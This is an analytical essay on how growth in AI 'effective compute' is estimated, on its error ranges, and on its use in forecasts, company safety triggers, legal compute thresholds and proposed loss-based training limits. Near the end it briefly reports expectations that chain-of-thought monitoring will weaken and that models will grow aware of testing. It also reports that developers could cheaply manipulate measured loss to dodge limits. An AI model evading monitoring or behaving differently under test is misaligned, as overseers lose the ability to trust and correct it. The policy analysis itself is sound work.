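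## Sources of error and the resulting ranges

An estimate of growth in effective compute combines training compute, capability scores and a slope that links the two. The compute figures can have the largest errors, sometimes more than tenfold for a single model.

### Undisclosed training compute

Meta published enough about its Llama models for outsiders to calculate their training compute with little uncertainty. For most closed models, outsiders have to infer it, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods for doing so.

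The preferred one is to count operations, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. It works only if the developer has revealed the model's size and the amount of training data. The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × top speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run reaches, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed utilization of 30% the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Assuming 50% instead would raise it to 1.4 × 10²².

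The number format can matter more, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. MedBERT's developers did not report which format they used for the medical language model or how they used the chip's specialised hardware, and Epoch AI notes that these details could change the estimate fourfold.

The third method infers compute from benchmark scores. The analyst fits sigmoid curves to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off the compute at which the curves reach the new model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute, because the argument would be circular. The method also hides gains in efficiency. If a model is twice as efficient as those used to fit the curves, the method assigns it twice its true compute.

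Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate one of three labels, which represent 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time. With a 31-fold margin, GPT-4's compute multiplier of 0.18, relative to the ECI trend line, could be anywhere between 0.006 and 5.6. At the low end, GPT-4 would have used nearly twice as much compute as Grok 3, which came out two years later, so the margin is probably too wide for GPT-4.

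### Kaplan's disclosure

The clearest public evidence that outside estimates of training compute err in one direction is a December 2026 statement by Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, that they had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed the compute figure on the same day.

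Kaplan is in a position to know, but outsiders can't determine from an upper limit for "most" models how large their errors were or which models are the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of frontier models, wrote in a reply to backslashN that he thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The models below the limit would then include some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8.

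Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 series, which was at least three times too high if those models are among the ones Anthropic meant. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic may have trained the models with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which roughly halves the number of operations a chip performs in a given time. The models may also be smaller than Nesov assumed, with about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and Anthropic may have used fewer training tokens per parameter. None of Nesov's original assumptions was unreasonable on its own, but they all raised the estimate.

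### Levels and trends

Suppose outsiders estimate that a model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it actually used 10²⁶, and that an older recipe would have needed 3 × 10²⁷ to match its score. The model would appear to be 10 times as efficient as the older recipe when it is actually 30 times as efficient. Any threefold overestimate of compute reduces the inferred multiplier to a third of its true value. On the ECI, the same error lowers the model's residual by about 5 points.

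Errors in compute estimates change the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress only if they change over time. If every model's compute estimate is three times too high, every multiplier is three times too low and the rate stays the same. But if the estimates are right at first and the overestimate then grows steadily to threefold over two years, the estimated rate is too low by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. An estimate of 6× a year should then have been about 10×. If instead the overestimate starts at threefold and shrinks steadily to nothing over the two years, it should have been about 3.5×.

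Kaplan's statement is about models from 2026. If outsiders assumed that Anthropic's training runs kept growing at the historical pace, but the runs grew more slowly, then the error in outsiders' compute estimates has grown, and estimates of algorithmic progress that include those models are too low. Most published yearly rates cover only the period up to 2025, so the statement has little direct bearing on them.

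This problem affects estimates of growth in effective compute much less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates that growth from only the rise in frontier capability and the compute slope, k, which it estimates from Llama models with well-documented compute. Correcting the compute figures for closed frontier models would leave total growth unchanged but attribute more of it to better methods and less to compute.

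Errors that scatter in both directions also bias a pooled fit, because they don't cancel out. They spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores, which flattens the fitted slope. If the true compute figures had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, independent errors the size of the "Confident" margin would flatten the slope by about 8%, and errors the size of the "Likely" margin by about 27%. A fit with a flatter slope overstates the difference in compute behind any gap in capability.

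### Compute and release date rise together

Even perfect compute figures would leave a second problem. Newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods, so release date and compute carry much of the same information. Pimpale and colleagues, for instance, tested forecasts that start from either one. Statisticians call this collinearity, and it makes a regression on both variables unreliable. In the simplest such regression,

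capability = k × ln(compute) + g × years + constant

where g is the yearly gain from better methods at fixed compute. If compute grew by exactly the same factor every year, say 4.17, its natural logarithm would rise by 1.43 a year, and capability would rise by 1.43k + g. The data would then reveal only this sum. A total of 0.55 units a year fits k = 0.12 and g = 0.38 exactly as well as k = 0.20 and g = 0.26. The first pair implies that efficiency improves about 23-fold a year, and the second implies less than fourfold.

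Training compute doesn't rise exactly in step with release date, so a regression can partly separate their effects, but the estimates are less precise. A correlation of 0.9 between date and log compute makes the standard errors 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 makes them 7 times as large. The estimates also depend heavily on the models that depart from the trend, which are some of the least suitable for measuring how ordinary training responds to compute. These are mainly recent small models, whose compute figures often leave out a teacher model's compute, and large models from developers that used their compute poorly.

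Slopes from model families avoid this problem, because the models in a family come out together and share a recipe, but the analyst has to assume that the slope carries over to other models. Meta's slope has to hold for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose recipes nobody outside can test. It also has to hold for much more capable models. The strongest Llama 3.1 model scores 129 on the ECI, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Applying the slope to Fable 5.2 therefore means extending it by 45 points, more than the distance from the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest Llama 3.1 model. The analyst also has to assume that better methods raise every model's score by the same amount regardless of compute. If they help large training runs more, the estimate depends on the compute at which the analyst compares recipes. In Davidson's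 made-up example, the same year of progress amounts to about 3.3-fold at the new model's compute and 2.5-fold at the old one's.

### From the slope to a range

Yearly growth in effective compute is e^(rise / k), where the rise is the yearly gain in capability and k is the slope of capability against log compute. The table combines three values of the rise (the Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate of 0.55 units and the two ends of its 95% interval) with three values of k (the highest, mean and lowest slopes of the Llama families).

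| Yearly rise in capability | k = 0.20 (Llama 2) | k = 0.168 (mean) | k = 0.12 (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9 | 15 | 43 |
| 0.55 | 16 | 26 | 98 |
| 0.67 | 29 | 54 | 270 |

With the rise held at its central value of 0.55, varying the slope gives answers from 16 to 98. Varying the rise with the slope held at its mean gives answers from 15 to 54, so the slope contributes more to the uncertainty. Varying both gives answers from about 9 to about 270.

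The range is lopsided because the slope, k, is in the denominator of an exponent. Growth falls from 26 to 20 if the true slope is 10% higher than the mean, and rises to 38 if it is 10% lower. Most people would consider a 10% error small for a slope estimated from a dozen models, and it is far smaller than the differences in slope between the Llama families.

The uncertainty looks smaller in orders of magnitude. The central estimate is that the frontier gains 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 1.0 to 2.4, so the number of orders of magnitude gained is known to within a factor of two in either direction. The multiplier itself is much less certain, and its range widens with time, reaching roughly 90 to 70,000 over two years.

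The corners of the table are also less likely than the middle, since each combines an extreme slope with an extreme trend. But the highest and lowest values of k are not very extreme, because they are two of only three measurements.

### Checking against physical compute

Growth in effective compute equals growth in physical compute multiplied by growth in efficiency, so dividing it by measured physical growth should give a sensible rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's median estimate of physical growth for the largest training runs since 2018 is 4.17-fold a year, with a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of 3.74 to 4.62.

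Training compute grew because chips became faster (1.41-fold a year), more chips were used (1.69-fold) and training runs became longer (1.53-fold). Multiplying these rates gives only about 3.6-fold a year, because missing data meant that each trend was estimated from a different set of models. For models where all three factors are known, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. The result also changed little when Epoch AI used the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, or started the data a year earlier or later. Utilization also seems to have improved slightly, by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had the data.

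In the central case, 26 divided by 4.17 is about 6.2, close to the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that the Rosetta Stone paper calculates from its recipe-quality term, b.

The agreement supports the arithmetic but is little evidence about k, because the other two slopes pass the same test. The paper used the same k to calculate b, so the two calculations have to agree as long as compute at the capability frontier grew at about the usual pace. The check does confirm that compute for the paper's record-setting models grew at about that pace.

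The division also allows a rough test of Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress dominated. On a logarithmic scale, physical growth of 4.17-fold accounts for 44% of the central 26-fold growth, which leaves 56% for better methods and data. Their share is 69% with k = 0.12 and 48% with k = 0.20. A share of 56% only weakly supports "dominated". But if the compute of record-setting models has grown only twofold a year recently, the central share rises to 79%, and overestimates of recent compute would have hidden such a slowdown. So Kaplan's claim is plausible for Anthropic's 2026 models, but the public data can't confirm it.

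Other measures of compute growth can't replace the figure for training runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fourfold annual growth is close to 4.17, but this spending covers everything the company runs, not just final training runs. It can grow fourfold a year while the compute used for the largest Claude training run grows much more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but they are measuring the supply of chips to the whole industry.

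### Which models enter the data

Datasets of published models are not random samples. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* lists reliable documentation and notability among its inclusion criteria. Very large models attract attention whatever their scores, but a small model usually needs an unusually good score to be noticed, so the small models in the data are better than typical small models. This flattens the pooled slope, which leads to overestimates of growth in effective compute.

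Closed models too poorly documented for a usable compute estimate drop out of any analysis that needs one, and many of them are frontier models. The open models that remain may have been distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of closed ones. The Rosetta Stone paper removes the distilled models it can identify, but a model whose developer doesn't disclose distillation stays in the data with its compute understated, so it looks more efficient than it is. If undisclosed distillation has become more common, it also raises the estimated rate of progress.

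Looking only at record-setting models overstates the frontier, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured score happens to be too high. The overstatement tends to grow with the number of models competing. Suppose that all the competitors are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2.7 points, the value implied by the ECI's interval for GPT-4. The highest of 5 scores will be about 3 points too high on average, and the highest of 20 about 5 points too high. If the field grew from 5 models to 20 in a year, the frontier would appear to rise by 2 points even with no progress. This upward bias is minor compared with actual growth of about 14 points a year.

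### Faulty questions, ceilings and test conditions

Some benchmarks contain many faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of them, a model that deserves 98% will score about 93%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the logistic formula converts that difference to 0.65 capability units, more than a year of frontier progress. Composite indices are less affected because they also use the model's scores on other benchmarks, but the error still makes the strongest models look weaker and growth look slower. Epoch AI has started to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

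Guessing distorts scores at the low end of the scale. The formula in the Rosetta Stone paper assumes that a very weak model scores 0%, but on a multiple-choice test with four options it will score about 25% by guessing. Weak models therefore look better than they are. This narrows the gap between old and new models, which makes progress look slower. It also narrows the gaps between small and large Llama models, which lowers k and makes each unit of progress look like more compute. If an error shrinks both kinds of gap by the same proportion, it cancels out when the analyst divides one by the other. Errors from score ceilings are less likely to cancel, since ceilings affect recent frontier models much more than Llama models.

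Perfect scores are another source of error. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score corresponds to infinite capability, and an analyst who works with log-odds has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Replacing it with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, this choice changes the capability estimate by more than one unit. Tim H (2026) points out this kind of sensitivity in the current index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on the replacement value.

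The outside results in the Rosetta Stone data come from evaluators who used different prompts and scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). Token limits also differ, which can make progress look faster or slower than it is.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the public ECI but 179.4 on Anthropic's version, which uses the company's best internal configuration for its own models. At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap is equivalent to a 3- to 4-fold difference in compute. The configuration may explain only part of the gap, since the two indices may differ in other ways.

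The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges that its selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Reasoning training has helped most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so this selection probably shows faster progress than a broader one would. The benchmarks' weights are somewhat arbitrary too. The method works with whole benchmarks rather than individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

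### The choice of curve

The analyst also chooses the shape of the trend over time. The central figure of 0.55 units a year assumes one straight line through all the record-setting models. If the line bends in April 2024, where the Rosetta Stone paper found its best-fitting break, the mean slope implies that effective compute grew about 8-fold a year before the bend and about 60-fold a year after it.

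The acceleration was a factor of 1.95, just below the paper's detection threshold of 2, so neither a single trend line nor one with a bend is clearly right. The single line is a fair summary of the whole period, but if the bend is real, that line understates recent growth by more than half.

The choice of curve linking capability to benchmark scores is a smaller source of error. It mainly affects the newest models, in an unknown direction.

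### What the intervals leave out

A statistical interval describes how much an estimate would vary if the same method were applied to different data of the same kind. The calculation treats the method's assumptions as true. For example, the bent line has rates of 0.352 and 0.689 on either side of the bend, both outside the 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval is reasonable for the slope of one straight line, but it does not allow for the possibility that one straight line is the wrong description.

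Epoch AI calculated its interval for annual growth in physical compute by resampling the models 500 times. This shows how much the result depends on which models are in the dataset, but it can't reveal an error that recent compute figures share. If the figures were accurate at the start of six years of data but overestimates grew steadily to threefold by the end, true growth would have been about 3.5-fold a year, below the bottom of the published range.

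Some published error bars are not statistical intervals and have no stated probability of containing the true value. For individual capability scores, the Rosetta Stone paper sets the bar by shifting a model's capability until the total error of the fit rises by 5%, which shows how tightly the data constrain the score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the ECI that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates for each model. These estimates still depend on the assumption that one number describes a model's capability, and they don't include the uncertainty in converting capability to compute.

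That step has no good statistical interval, because it rests on only three Llama slopes, all from one company. Treating them as a random sample of all the slopes that developers might have gives a conventional 95% interval for the mean of about 0.06 to 0.27, which would put annual growth in effective compute anywhere from 8-fold to several thousandfold. The upper figure is not believable, because efficiency would have to improve more than a thousandfold a year on top of the growth in physical compute.

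The range from 9 to 270 is therefore best read as a sensitivity range. It shows how the result changes under other defensible values of the slope and the trend, and nobody can attach a probability to it. It also leaves out several of the errors above. Every figure in the range assumes that k stays the same at higher capabilities. If k changes, the true figure could fall above or below the range. Measuring a fourth slope, from a recent non-Meta model family with known compute, would narrow the range more than any refinement of the statistics.

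## Effective compute in forecasts and safety thresholds

By the estimates above, effective compute at the frontier grows between 9-fold and 270-fold a year. Forecasters, AI companies and legislators have used the concept despite this uncertainty, which matters more for some decisions than for others.

### Forecasting a slowdown in compute

Developers can't quadruple their compute every year forever, because the cost would outgrow any budget. How much AI progress then slows depends on whether methods keep improving at the same pace with less compute.

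Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they would not. They forecast METR's time horizon, here the length of software task (in human working time) that AI agents complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

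C is training compute, and A is the compute multiplier from better methods. Their product, A × C, is effective compute, which the function F converts into a time horizon. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The exponent λ describes how much additional experiments help. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each further proportional gain takes more experiments than the last.

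Dividing the second equation by A gives the proportional growth of A, which depends on E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. If methods improve faster than this, the ratio falls and slows them down, and if they improve more slowly, it rises and speeds them up. Progress therefore settles at

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

where growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any adjustment to this rate takes only months. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of a developer's research and development compute, then

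growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Compute and time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates, so in this model γ must have been constant. With γ constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using time horizons mostly inferred from benchmark scores. After they adjusted compute for the balance of parameters and data, a single slope of 0.454 explained 95% of the variation within the groups they compared. At that slope, ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Two model families are limited evidence, and the relationship flattened slightly at the top of the range.

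The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, which imply growth near the historical pace until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. Agents then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

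### If methods improve regardless of compute

The forecast changes a lot if better methods don't depend on compute. The same data imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year (95% interval 1.9 to 37). With a slope of 0.454, effective compute must grow about 14× a year for the time horizon to double every seven months. After algorithmic progress is accounted for, physical compute must grow 3.9× a year. The table shows how long the time horizon would take to double under each assumption.

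| Yearly growth in compute | Methods depend on compute | Methods improve 3.5× a year regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9-fold, as before | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold (half the logarithmic rate) | 14 months | 9 months |
| None | Growth fades towards zero | 14 months |

If progress in methods depends on compute, a slowdown in compute growth also slows methods, so this forecast is the same however much past progress came from each. If methods improve independently of compute, the forecast depends heavily on that split, because halving the growth rate of compute removes half of compute's contribution to progress. Estimates of that contribution vary widely.

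We can't tell from past data which assumption is right, because compute grew steadily throughout the period. There is good reason to expect some dependence on compute, since researchers need it to test ideas and some of the best ideas help only in large training runs. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations doesn't contradict the model, because Anthropic's total compute was still growing quickly and could have supported more experiments.

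The model is weaker in its treatment of labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input and find that halving the growth rate of compute still lowers time horizon growth by about 45%. But they exclude the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to speed it up without more compute. The forecast's dates are probably too late, because they extend a trend that ended in 2025 and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. The forecast is more useful for its explanation of how slower compute growth would also slow progress in methods.

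### Triggers in company policies

AI companies wrote effective compute into their safety policies as a trigger for retesting models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for dangerous-capability tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months regardless of compute growth. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations after a more than twofold increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough.

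At the central estimate of 26-fold annual growth in effective compute, the frontier passes a fourfold step about every five months. Across the estimated range of 9-fold to 270-fold growth, the interval is between three and eight months. That would have been precise enough for planning tests, but deciding whether a particular model has passed the fourfold threshold is harder. On the public ECI, a fourfold increase corresponds to only 5 to 7 points and a twofold increase to about 3, which is close to the standard error of GPT-4's score.

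The problem became public in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company said the model was more capable than its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, but had not reached the fourfold threshold. People in an online discussion disagreed about what Anthropic had measured.

One definition of effective compute is physical compute times a multiplier for the training recipe, measured on models with the best balance of parameters and data. Another is the compute that a well-balanced reference model would need to perform equally well. The two definitions give different values for a small model trained on far more text than is optimal for its compute.

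Suppose an older model was trained with 10²⁵ operations and the best balance of model size and training data. A newer, smaller model with the same recipe uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations but performs only as well as a balanced model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. The company has to run its tests under the first definition, because effective compute has risen fivefold, but not under the second, because it has risen only threefold.

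Neither participant knew of a detailed public description of Anthropic's calculation, but the losses that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 allow a rough check. Loss fell from 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, this drop is equivalent to about three times the compute. With an exponent of −0.155 and a floor, the factor is 1.7 if the floor is 0.1, 3.3 if it is 0.2, and almost 5 if it is 0.22. Anthropic's statement is therefore plausible if the company measured loss.

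A trigger based on loss would not have required new tests for the upgrade from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the two models had the same loss. A trigger based on benchmarks would have, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was equivalent to at least 9 times the compute. Anthropic's October 2024 policy partly addressed this problem by also requiring an assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

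By 2025 the policy also defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. That is about two years of progress at the 35-fold annual rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. The thousandfold figure depends heavily on the compute slope. If frontier capability rose at twice the Rosetta Stone paper's rate, effective compute would grow about 240-fold a year with the Llama 2 slope and 9,600-fold with the Llama 3.1 slope. Testing directly whether capability is rising twice as fast avoids this dependence, because the slope cancels out of the ratio.

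Both companies have moved away from effective compute as a trigger. OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies on regular risk reports. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced a capability index that combines internal and public benchmarks to track the pace of progress in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike loss, an index includes the effects of post-training, but it is noisier.

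### Legal thresholds and how they age

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on physical compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order from 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number in a law later that year.

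A fixed compute threshold doesn't adjust for better methods, so models trained just below it become more capable every year. Over three years, effective compute at the threshold grows by a factor of 27 if progress is 3× a year, and by a factor of 216 if it is 6× a year. The table applies these factors to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and converts them to ECI points, using 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute.

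| Yearly algorithmic progress | Effective compute at the threshold after three years | Gain in capability | Threshold needed to catch the original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 13–16 points | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 21–26 points | 4.6 × 10²² |

Real models have gained at least this much. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, which came out less than three years earlier. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, which puts it below the EU threshold. Distillation may account for part of the difference, but a regulator concerned with what the model can do has little reason to subtract that part.

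For the same reason, the rate that matters to a regulator is how quickly the compute any developer needs to reach a given capability falls. Efficiency gains at the frontier may understate this rate. At Scher's median catch-up rate of 16× a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 4,000 in three years.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge this erosion but still defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They think a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations should then determine which safeguards those models need. Compute suits the first step because developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Developers also have a reason not to evade the threshold, since training with less compute usually produces a less capable model for a given recipe. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute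 a better proxy for risk, but much harder to measure.

The filter may catch too many harmless models, which mainly wastes effort, or it may miss dangerous ones. A threshold lowered in step with algorithmic progress would miss fewer dangerous models but catch more harmless ones. The table's lowest figure, 4.6 × 10²² operations, is less than Meta used to train the smallest Llama 2 model in 2023. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold over time, for instance if models just above it turn out to pose little risk.

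Epoch AI argues that regularly updating compute thresholds could account for better pretraining methods, but probably not for the changing mix of reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. Tools complicate this further because they can make a deployed model more capable without more training. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute, which is enough for the thresholds to work as a first filter.

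Kaplan's disclosure weakens that defence for a threshold of 10²⁶, because a filter based only on each model's compute would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU's lower threshold is less likely to miss such models, and the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. A regulator with that power can tolerate considerable uncertainty about algorithmic progress, because it doesn't have to rely on the threshold alone to identify every dangerous model.

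### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using loss instead. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, which gives as one possible milestone a successor to today's methods for monitoring a model's chain of thought. Pachocki expects those methods to get worse as models improve, and expects models to become more aware that they are being tested.

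The proposal came with data showing that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, by Cotra and Denain's estimate. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman endorsed common limits and that Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to base them on.

A threshold based on loss has an advantage over one based on physical compute, because a better architecture or better pretraining data usually lowers loss. The limit still applies to a developer who reaches it with a tenth of the usual compute. However, improvements in post-training would make models at a fixed loss more capable over time. At the rate Ivanov measured for open-weight models, ECI scores at the same loss would rise by about 21 points in three years. Scores at a fixed compute threshold would rise by the same amount if algorithmic progress were 6× a year.

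That gap is Kaplan's first objection, since a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The second is that developers can manipulate the number. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong. A compute threshold is harder to evade because using less compute normally weakens the model. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Auditors could make such sabotage harder by keeping the test text secret and inspecting the training process.

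Even honest developers would need a common scale, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different tokenisers and different test texts. In response to Davidmanheim's concern, several OpenAI employees said that adjusting for tokenisers would be easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. They are probably right about tokenisers, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the difference. Choosing a test text that is fair to every developer would be harder.

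Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements", so a combined limit could also cover reinforcement learning. The objection is much stronger against a limit on loss alone than against a combined limit.

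Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, citing Kaplan's reply. If methods improved sixfold during a one-year pause, the first model trained afterwards could gain 7 to 9 ECI points without more compute. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues for this reason that AI research itself should be restricted, preferably through caps on compute.

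Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute.

Enforcing Stein-Perlman's caps would require figures on how developers allocate compute, because a developer can keep its final training runs small while it expands its experiments. The effect of a cap on all research compute depends on whether algorithmic progress needs growing experimental compute, an assumption on which the forecasts differ. If it does, the cap would eventually nearly stop the growth of time horizons. If methods improve 3.5× a year regardless, time horizons would still double about every 14 months.
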